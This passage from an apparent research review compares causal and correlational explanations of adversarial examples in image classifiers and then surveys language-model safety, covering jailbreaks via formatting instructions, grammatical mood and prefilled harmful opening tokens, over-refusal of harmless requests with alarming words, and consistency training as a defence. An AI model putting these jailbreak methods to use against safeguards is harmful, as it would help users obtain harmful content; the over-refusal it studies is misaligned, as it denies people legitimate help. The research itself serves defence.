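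They measured separation as 1 minus the distance correlation between the content and style codes. Distance correlation is 0 only if two variables are independent. Across the 12 trained networks, separation had a correlation of −0.82 with the accuracy lost under attack, which they call strong evidence that causal separation helps. The results for CIFAR-10 show some problems with this reading:

| Method | Adversarial training? | Separation | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under seven attacks |
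|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CAMA | no | 0.93 | 35.1% | 23.3% |
| CausalAdv | yes | 0.85 | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| DICE | yes | 0.33 | 79.3% | 39.7% |
| CaaM | no | 0.06 | 83.6% | 4.5% |

Deep CAMA loses little accuracy under attack partly because its accuracy is low to begin with. When Ness and colleagues used accuracy under attack instead of the loss of accuracy, the correlation with separation was 0.43 and no longer statistically significant.

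CaaM strongly influences the result. It separates content from style least, and in its original form it is the only one of the four methods that was not designed for, or tested against, manipulated images. Without its three networks, the correlation with lost accuracy, recalculated from the published figures, weakens from −0.82 to −0.48, which is not significant for nine networks. Comparing the two adversarially trained methods, CausalAdv and DICE, is more informative. On CIFAR-100, they had separations of 0.90 and 0.20 but similar accuracies under attack, 23.7% and 22.3%.

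The measure is also flawed because correctly separating style from content does not make them independent if they are correlated, as the causal account requires. In the earlier example, the true content and the faint mark have a distance correlation of 0.8, so a network that recovered both perfectly would score only 0.2. A network could score close to 1 by filling its style code with random noise. CausalAdv's style code was in fact almost useless for reconstructing the image.

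Ness and colleagues acknowledge that four methods and three simple datasets do not allow a firm conclusion. A stronger test would vary the separation within one method and keep everything else the same.

### Attacks that carry no useful features

If attacks work by exploiting a correlation between style and label, they should fail where no such correlation exists. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed attacks that seem to use no predictive feature.

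The method looks for a perturbation that fools one network but leaves ten others, trained on the same data, with the correct answer. It minimises

$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

where f is the network under attack, the f_i are the other ten, y is the correct label and y_target is the class the attacker wants. A pattern that really predicts the target class would probably sway the other networks too, so the second term discourages it.

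Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in its version with a fixed shift of labels. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on clean images after training on relabelled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

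Networks trained on the relabelled images from the new attack learned from what a person would see in the images. They gave the shifted label to 75.9% of ordinary test images, so they had learned almost nothing about the target classes from the perturbations.

In a second demonstration, every image is nearly all black or nearly all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and the colour determines the class. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran flipped 10% of the training labels and trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images until it fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its prediction on nearly every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

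The pixel noise is style, but it is uncorrelated with the label. A defender could reply that the network memorised noise patterns that matched the flipped labels by chance. That seems right, but the vulnerability then comes from overfitting, which a causal graph of the data does not describe.

These results count equally against the claim that all adversarial examples exploit useful features, but Ilyas and colleagues do not make that claim. They pointed out in their reply that Nakkiran's attacks do not transfer to other networks, which supports their view that transferable attacks work through features shared by many networks.

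Nakkiran considers their definition of non-robust features empty because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart, like the second encoder in the earlier example, that agrees with it on all natural data. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under the literal definition, so no attack could refute the correlational account by succeeding without them.

### Interference between stored features

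A more recent explanation is that networks are vulnerable because of how they store information. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and activating one feature partly activates others.

Suppose a network receives a number for each of four classes and has to store all four numbers in two dimensions. The correct label is the class with the largest number. The network could assign the classes to the directions north, east, south and west, so that the score for each class is its own number minus the number for the opposite class. If the inputs are 0.5 for north, 0.4 for east and 0 for the other two, the network correctly answers north. If an attacker raises the south input to 0.15, the score for north drops to 0.35 and the network answers east, although the correct label is still north. When most inputs are usually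 zero, opposite classes are rarely both nonzero, so the network makes few mistakes on natural data.

This example has no style variable, because all four inputs help determine the label. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on larger versions of this task. Networks with fewer dimensions than classes were over 95% accurate but vulnerable to attack. The perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those predicted from the overlaps, where 1 means the same direction. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the networks had as many dimensions as classes.

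Vulnerability can therefore arise without any correlation between style and label. It also depended on the network's width, which is not part of a causal graph or a list of correlations in the data.

The data still affected whether attacks transferred between networks. When inputs for different classes were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. The figure rose to 98% when the inputs were correlated in a way that forced the same arrangement on every network, so a correlation between content variables was enough to produce this transfer.

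Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether the number of features a network stores affects its vulnerability to adversarial examples, and whether adversarial training changes that number. They used small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features active less often led the networks to store more of them, and vulnerability generally rose. Adversarial training led the networks to store fewer.

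Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features adversarially trained networks give up. The data had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that were a thirtieth the size of the strong ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features in every setting, while ordinary training dropped none in some settings.

That outcome is unsurprising, because the attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, while no weak feature could exceed 0.2. The network therefore could not protect the weak features. But the experiment does separate faintness from causal role, because the network had to reconstruct all 100 features, which made the weak ones as much a part of the right answer as the strong ones. Adversarial training removed the weak ones anyway, as the correlational account would lead us to expect.

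The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. They then checked whether overlaps between classes in that layer predicted how an attack would affect the scores of unrelated classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

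Nobody can directly measure superposition in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a small number of features at a time. The activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18s was easier to reconstruct, which they interpreted as less superposition. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) later reported that adversarial training reduced the reconstruction error by 2.65% in the language model GPT-2 Small. These results fit the superposition account, but they do not show that reducing superposition would make a real network robust.

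### Are the exploited features real?

Style variables such as lighting and texture help determine an image, regardless of which model is later trained on it. If attacks exploit style, what they change should therefore also be useful to networks that learn in other ways.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with ordinary training on labels and with three methods that learn without labels, by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they built one dataset that kept only the robust features of CIFAR-10 images and another that kept only the non-robust ones. They trained networks on each dataset, added a simple classifier on top, and divided its accuracy by what the same method achieved with the original images.

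For robust features, this ratio was at least 0.79 for every method. For non-robust features, it was 0.31 for the worst method and 0.43 for the method that matches altered copies. Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods, although they transferred well between network designs trained on labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

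This counts somewhat against the idea that attacks exploit general factors such as lighting. But faintness could explain the result equally well. A network that fills in hidden patches loses little by ignoring a pattern that barely changes the pixels, and colour changes or cropping may destroy such a pattern. In the X-ray example, a trace of a tumour too faint for a radiologist to see might fail the same test, although it is a real sign of disease. The non-robust features were also of some use to the other methods. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a ratio of 0.31 would amount to guessing only if the method scored about 33% with the original images.

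Li and colleagues' results also challenge the correlational account. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on robust features alone produces a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues found that such a network scored only about 19% under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, twice the budget in the result given earlier. Networks trained on robust features by any of the four methods had almost no robustness to ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. The features in the data are evidently not the only source of vulnerability.

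### Which changes a predictor survives

The best argument for the causal account concerns changes in the source of the data. Suppose a faint mark on X-rays matches the diagnosis 90% of the time. The disease itself might cause the mark, or the mark might come from a scanner at a hospital that treats 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. The images and labels could be identical either way, so the mark would have the same correlation with the diagnosis and be equally easy to erase.

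Suppose a new hospital uses one scanner for all its patients, half of whom are sick. If the disease causes the mark, a classifier that reads the mark is still right 90% of the time. If the scanner causes it, either every patient has the mark or none does, so the classifier is right 50% of the time. We can predict this difference from the causal graph but not from the correlations in the original data.

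This lets the causal account predict more than the correlational one, but not about small perturbations. An attacker who can add or erase the mark can fool the classifier equally well in both worlds.

Some experiments support the causal account's advantage under new conditions. In the experiments of Veitch and colleagues, the causal direction predicted which training penalty would work. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) presents a method that enforces independence conditions derived from a causal graph. On real data from several sources, the method was more accurate on the worst source than every method it was compared with, but its average accuracy was only competitive.

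The main contrary evidence comes from Nastl and Hardt (2024), whose *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* found that predictors restricted to causal features did not generalise better to new domains. Their datasets suit the question well. Each one includes known causes of the outcome among many other features, and has data from inside and outside the original distribution, according to a later revision of *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023), which reuses them.

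Their finding is consistent with the hospital example, because a causal graph shows which correlations could break but not how far they will. In that example, the classifier that used only content was right 80% of the time, and the one that followed the mark was right 90% of the time. In a new domain, the mark's match with the label would have to fall below 80% before using content alone was more accurate. If most real changes are milder than that, ignoring the mark lowers accuracy in most new domains. Causal predictors should then do better than correlational ones in the most unfavourable domains, as the TCRI results suggest, but may do worse on average.

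A norm-bounded attacker can reverse only the correlations that depend on faint patterns, and the causal graph does not show which patterns are faint. Causal predictors are therefore not necessarily more valuable against attacks than in new hospitals, even though an attacker creates the worst case on purpose.

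## Language models: harmful content and surface wording

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but rewording a request can defeat that training. Here, content is what a request asks for and the harm an answer could do, while style is its wording, format, language or register. The label is whether the model should refuse.

### How training data could tie wording to refusal

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, split a prompt X into its intent C and "shortcut" features S, which correlate with refusal in the training data but don't determine whether the request is harmful. Their examples of S are alarming words and the markers that chat software puts around a message. They don't draw a causal graph, but one with a confounder fits their description:

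$$C \to X \leftarrow S, \qquad C \to Y, \qquad C \leftarrow U \to S$$

Y is the correct decision, to refuse or to answer, and U is the data collection method. If the harmful requests came from lists of blunt demands and the harmless ones from everyday chats, U affects both the intent and the wording.

In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 harmful requests and 9,000 harmless ones, and a certain alarming word appears in 80% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. A model that refuses whenever it sees the word is right 97.1% of the time, and about 90% of the requests with the word are harmful. If someone added the word to every request, only 10% of the requests with the word would be harmful. The model also answers harmful requests that avoid the word and refuses harmless ones that contain it.

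Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn such rules first because following them is simpler than judging intent. When they trained a model by reinforcement learning, the reward was close to its maximum after about 40 steps, but refusals of harmless requests kept rising until about step 100.

### Harmful requests in a different form

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, asked whether ordinary formatting instructions can have this effect. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and removed the words that only specified a format. By the same method, "create a list of healthy snacks" would become "healthy snacks". Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often to the full requests than to the shortened ones.

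Xiao and colleagues call the removed words irrelevant to the harmful intent, but removing them also turns a request into a topic. "Healthy snacks" doesn't ask for anything, so a model can respond to it without doing what the original asked. Some of the difference may come from this change rather than from style.

Their training experiments avoid this problem by testing the same requests before and after training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 harmless instructions that all asked for one format, and repeated this for six formats. Harmful requests in the matching format then succeeded 13 to 57 percentage points more often. Adding ordinary safety examples reduced this increase, but the success rate still rose in some formats, by up to 17 points. With just 50 safety examples in the matching format, the success rate fell below its starting level for all six. Training had evidently linked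 the format to compliance, and a few counterexamples were enough to break the link.

The grammatical form of a harmful request can also affect whether a model answers it. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 harmful requests in eight grammatical forms and gave them to 16 models, with ten attempts each. A request counted as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer. In the form that worked best against each model, the success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for direct commands.

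They then looked for the cause inside Gemma-2 2B, a small model, and found an internal feature associated with commands. Among harmful requests in the other forms, strengthening this feature made the model refuse every one it had previously answered, while strengthening random features made it refuse only 18% of them. Weakening the feature on direct commands made the model give harmful answers to only 8% of the requests it had refused. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on both the harmfulness of a request and its grammar.

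Klerings and colleagues also tested whether training data could produce this dependence. In three public datasets used to train chat models, between 59% and 87% of prompts ended in a command, depending on the dataset and training stage. They trained Llama-3.1-8B from its base version with different safety examples:

| Safety examples | Success of harmful commands | Highest success among the other seven forms |
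|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% |
| Commands only | 0% | 85% |
| Mixed forms | 23% | 13% |

Klerings and colleagues summarise the improvement as a drop in the worst case from 85% to 8%, which is correct for the form that had been worst. But direct commands, which had never succeeded before, now succeeded 23% of the time. They suggest this happened because the rest of the training data still consisted mostly of commands that the model should obey. Rebalancing only the safety examples may have taught the model to treat a command as evidence that a request is harmless.

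Form can also affect whether a model refuses when two prompts express the same commitment. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examines 13 cases in which a model refused one prompt but not another that explicitly endorsed the same proposition. Adding back the difference between the model's internal states for the two prompts restored refusal in 12 of the cases.

In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) learned a causal graph from 35,000 jailbreak attempts on seven models, using 37 prompt features. The attempts came from only 100 templates, so it is hard to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. Changing one feature at a time gives clearer evidence of each feature's effect.

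### Harmless requests with alarming words

Two standard tests measure the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. XSTest contains harmless requests that people wrote to look unsafe, along with unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of more than 1,000 harmless requests that models often refuse.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that 59% of the harmless XSTest requests were refused, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless instructions. The refusal rate was still 100% for harmful requests without alarming words, so harm mattered more than keywords. But these groups contain different requests, which may differ in more than vocabulary.

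In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless OR-Bench requests that a model had refused and replaced one influential word in each with a less alarming synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. Since the requests stayed essentially the same, this is good evidence that wording itself affects refusal.

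They also added alarming words that had nothing to do with the request. On 130 harmful requests that all eight models had previously answered, this raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. This test separates style from content less cleanly, because in 98.6% of the refusals in a related experiment with harmless requests, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted.

Safety training can greatly increase these mistaken refusals. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its average refusal rate on three sets of harmless requests rose from 1.7% to 74.3%. Their method reduced this to 31.0%, while the share of harmful requests the model blocked fell only from 99.9% to 97.1%.

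Most of the improvement came from adding harmless requests that contain alarming words. In the invented example, adding 800 such requests would reduce the harmful share of requests containing the word from 90% to 47%. Liu and colleagues choose the words by masking each one in turn and measuring how much the model's refusal changes. In a supervised version of the experiment, choosing words this way reduced mistaken refusals from 48.7% to 28.0%, but choosing words at random already reduced them to 35.3%.

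### Consistency training

Another approach is to train a model to respond the same way to two versions of a request. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind start with a clean prompt x and add text that should not change the response, such as a jailbreak, to obtain a wrapped prompt x̃. They therefore have both versions of the same input, which researchers who want counterfactual invariance usually lack.

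Their first method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), records the original model's response y to the clean prompt. It then trains the model to give that response to the wrapped prompt, by minimising

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde x), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$$

where π₀ is the original model and π_θ is the one in training. The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), compares internal activations h instead of responses:

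$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x) - h_{0,t,l}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here l is a layer of the network and t is a position in the text that the two prompts share at the end.

The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Preference training teaches the model to prefer its response to the clean prompt over its response to the wrapped one. "Older model's responses" means ordinary training on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

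| Training | Jailbreaks that succeed, ClearHarm | Jailbreaks that succeed, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

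BCT stops almost all the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the model then fails to answer more than a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, which resemble jailbreaks in style. The harmless test sets have only 86 and 105 requests, but this drop is too large to be chance.

The choice of training pairs may explain the mistaken refusals. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. The correct response to every wrapped prompt in this data is a refusal, so a model could do well by refusing anything that looks wrapped. It would then have learned a new correlation between style and refusal rather than invariance to style. Adding harmless requests in the same wrapping to the training data would break that correlation, and Irpan and colleagues expect that suitable extra data would reduce the mistaken refusals.

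In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) changed the method so that the model learns from its own current responses. The model answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model computes the probability of each word of that answer as a response to the clean prompt. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the frozen copy's.

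They tested this with an attacker that learned to defeat each defended model. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded on an average of 97% of harmful requests across three models. On the two Qwen models, it succeeded on about 12% and 4% with BCT, and on 0% and 1% with the new method. On the third model, gpt-oss-20b, the two defences were about equally robust, but BCT caused many more mistaken refusals and reduced accuracy to below 10% on three tests of general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to separate content from style, since a badly damaged model can resist them too.

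### When wording is part of the content

Consistency training requires someone to decide which words are irrelevant, which is often hard. Zhang and colleagues tried to replace the most influential word in harmful OR-Bench requests with a synonym that had no harmful associations. For a quarter of the requests, no such synonym existed because the word named the harm. Where a replacement was possible, it lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points.

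Information about the user is also hard to classify. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that models refused more often when a prompt was presented as coming from a lawyer or a supreme court. The study paraphrased these claims to check whether the exact wording caused the effect. Llama's refusals barely changed, at 11 and 12 out of 200 for the two versions of the lawyer's claim. The study concludes that the claim itself causes the effect. But the paraphrase raised Apertus's refusals from 34 to 57, so wording affected the size of the effect.

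A requester's professional role could reasonably change whether a request is harmful, and so could who would benefit from an answer, which would make both of them content. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prosocial and self-serving versions of 100 requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the prosocial versions 74.8% of the time and the self-serving versions 76.5% of the time. The similar rates could mean that the model rightly ignores a claim it can't verify, or that it fails to consider relevant information. With only 100 requests, the study also can't rule out a difference of up to about 10 points.

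A model that learns to ignore such details may give the same response even when the meaning changes, which is the text equivalent of an invariance-based error. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their training could teach a model to ignore too much.

### No agreed budget for changes to text

Text has no agreed equivalent of the ε-ball used for images. The number of edits is a poor guide to how much a request's meaning has changed, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning and rewriting every word may preserve it.

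Researchers rely on judgements of meaning to decide whether a rewritten request still asks for the same thing. Klerings and colleagues used a language model to rewrite requests and inspected samples by hand. Zhang and colleagues had one model propose synonyms and two others check them, and they name human checking as a next step. If a rewrite makes a harmful request vaguer or weaker, the model being tested may be right to change whether it refuses, because the content has changed.

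The correlational account uses the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, which require a set of allowed perturbations. For text, the obvious choice is every rewrite that preserves the request, but choosing that set already requires distinguishing content from style. The correlational account therefore loses an advantage it had over the causal account, because it can no longer define the attack without relying on meaning.

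### The label is a policy

The correct label for a photograph of a cow usually depends on the object shown, but whether a model should refuse a request depends on its developer's policy, which can change while the text stays the same. Old training examples then teach the model an outdated policy, a problem Irpan and colleagues call "specification staleness". BCT reduces this problem by training on the current model's own responses, but this only helps if that model already follows the new policy.

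A policy can also turn style into content. If a developer requires stricter answers for children, a childlike register is evidence about who is asking, and a model that ignored it would break the policy.

Counting refusals can't show whether a model follows its policy. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested how well models separated biology prompts they should refuse from those they should answer. It used Youden's J, which is the share of prompts a model correctly refuses in the first group minus the share it wrongly refuses in the second. A model that refuses everything scores 0. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but had a J near 0, while Grok 4.20 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 despite refusing about half as often. These rankings depend on how the benchmark classifies prompts.

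### Refusals only a few words deep

Some failures don't require any correlation between wording and refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% to 16.4% when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal.

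To see why this is fragile, split the probability of a harmful response h into its first token and the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make the product almost 0 by reducing the first factor while leaving the second at 1. If anything then causes the response to start differently, the model continues with the harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful response, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40.

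The wording of the request doesn't change in this test, so the model can fail even if it has identified the content correctly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful response gets longer, although special tokens are needed to reveal it.

Qi and colleagues reduced the problem by training on 256 examples in which a response often starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The failure rate fell to 2.8% with five harmful tokens supplied and to 4.5% with 40. For an attack that searches for disruptive text to add to the prompt, the rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Many such attacks are designed to make the response begin by agreeing, so they can exploit shallow training even though they change the prompt. The model's score for general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

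Later work supports both parts of this diagnosis. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard preference training did, including well into the response. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split refusals in training data into a stock statement and an explanation, and found that the stock statement contributes significantly to mistaken refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of GPT-4o's unexplained refusals were identical, but that newer models rely less on stock statements.

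However, deeper refusals are still sensitive to wording. Klerings and colleagues tested a defence based on the work of Qi and colleagues and found that it did not fix the failures caused by grammar.
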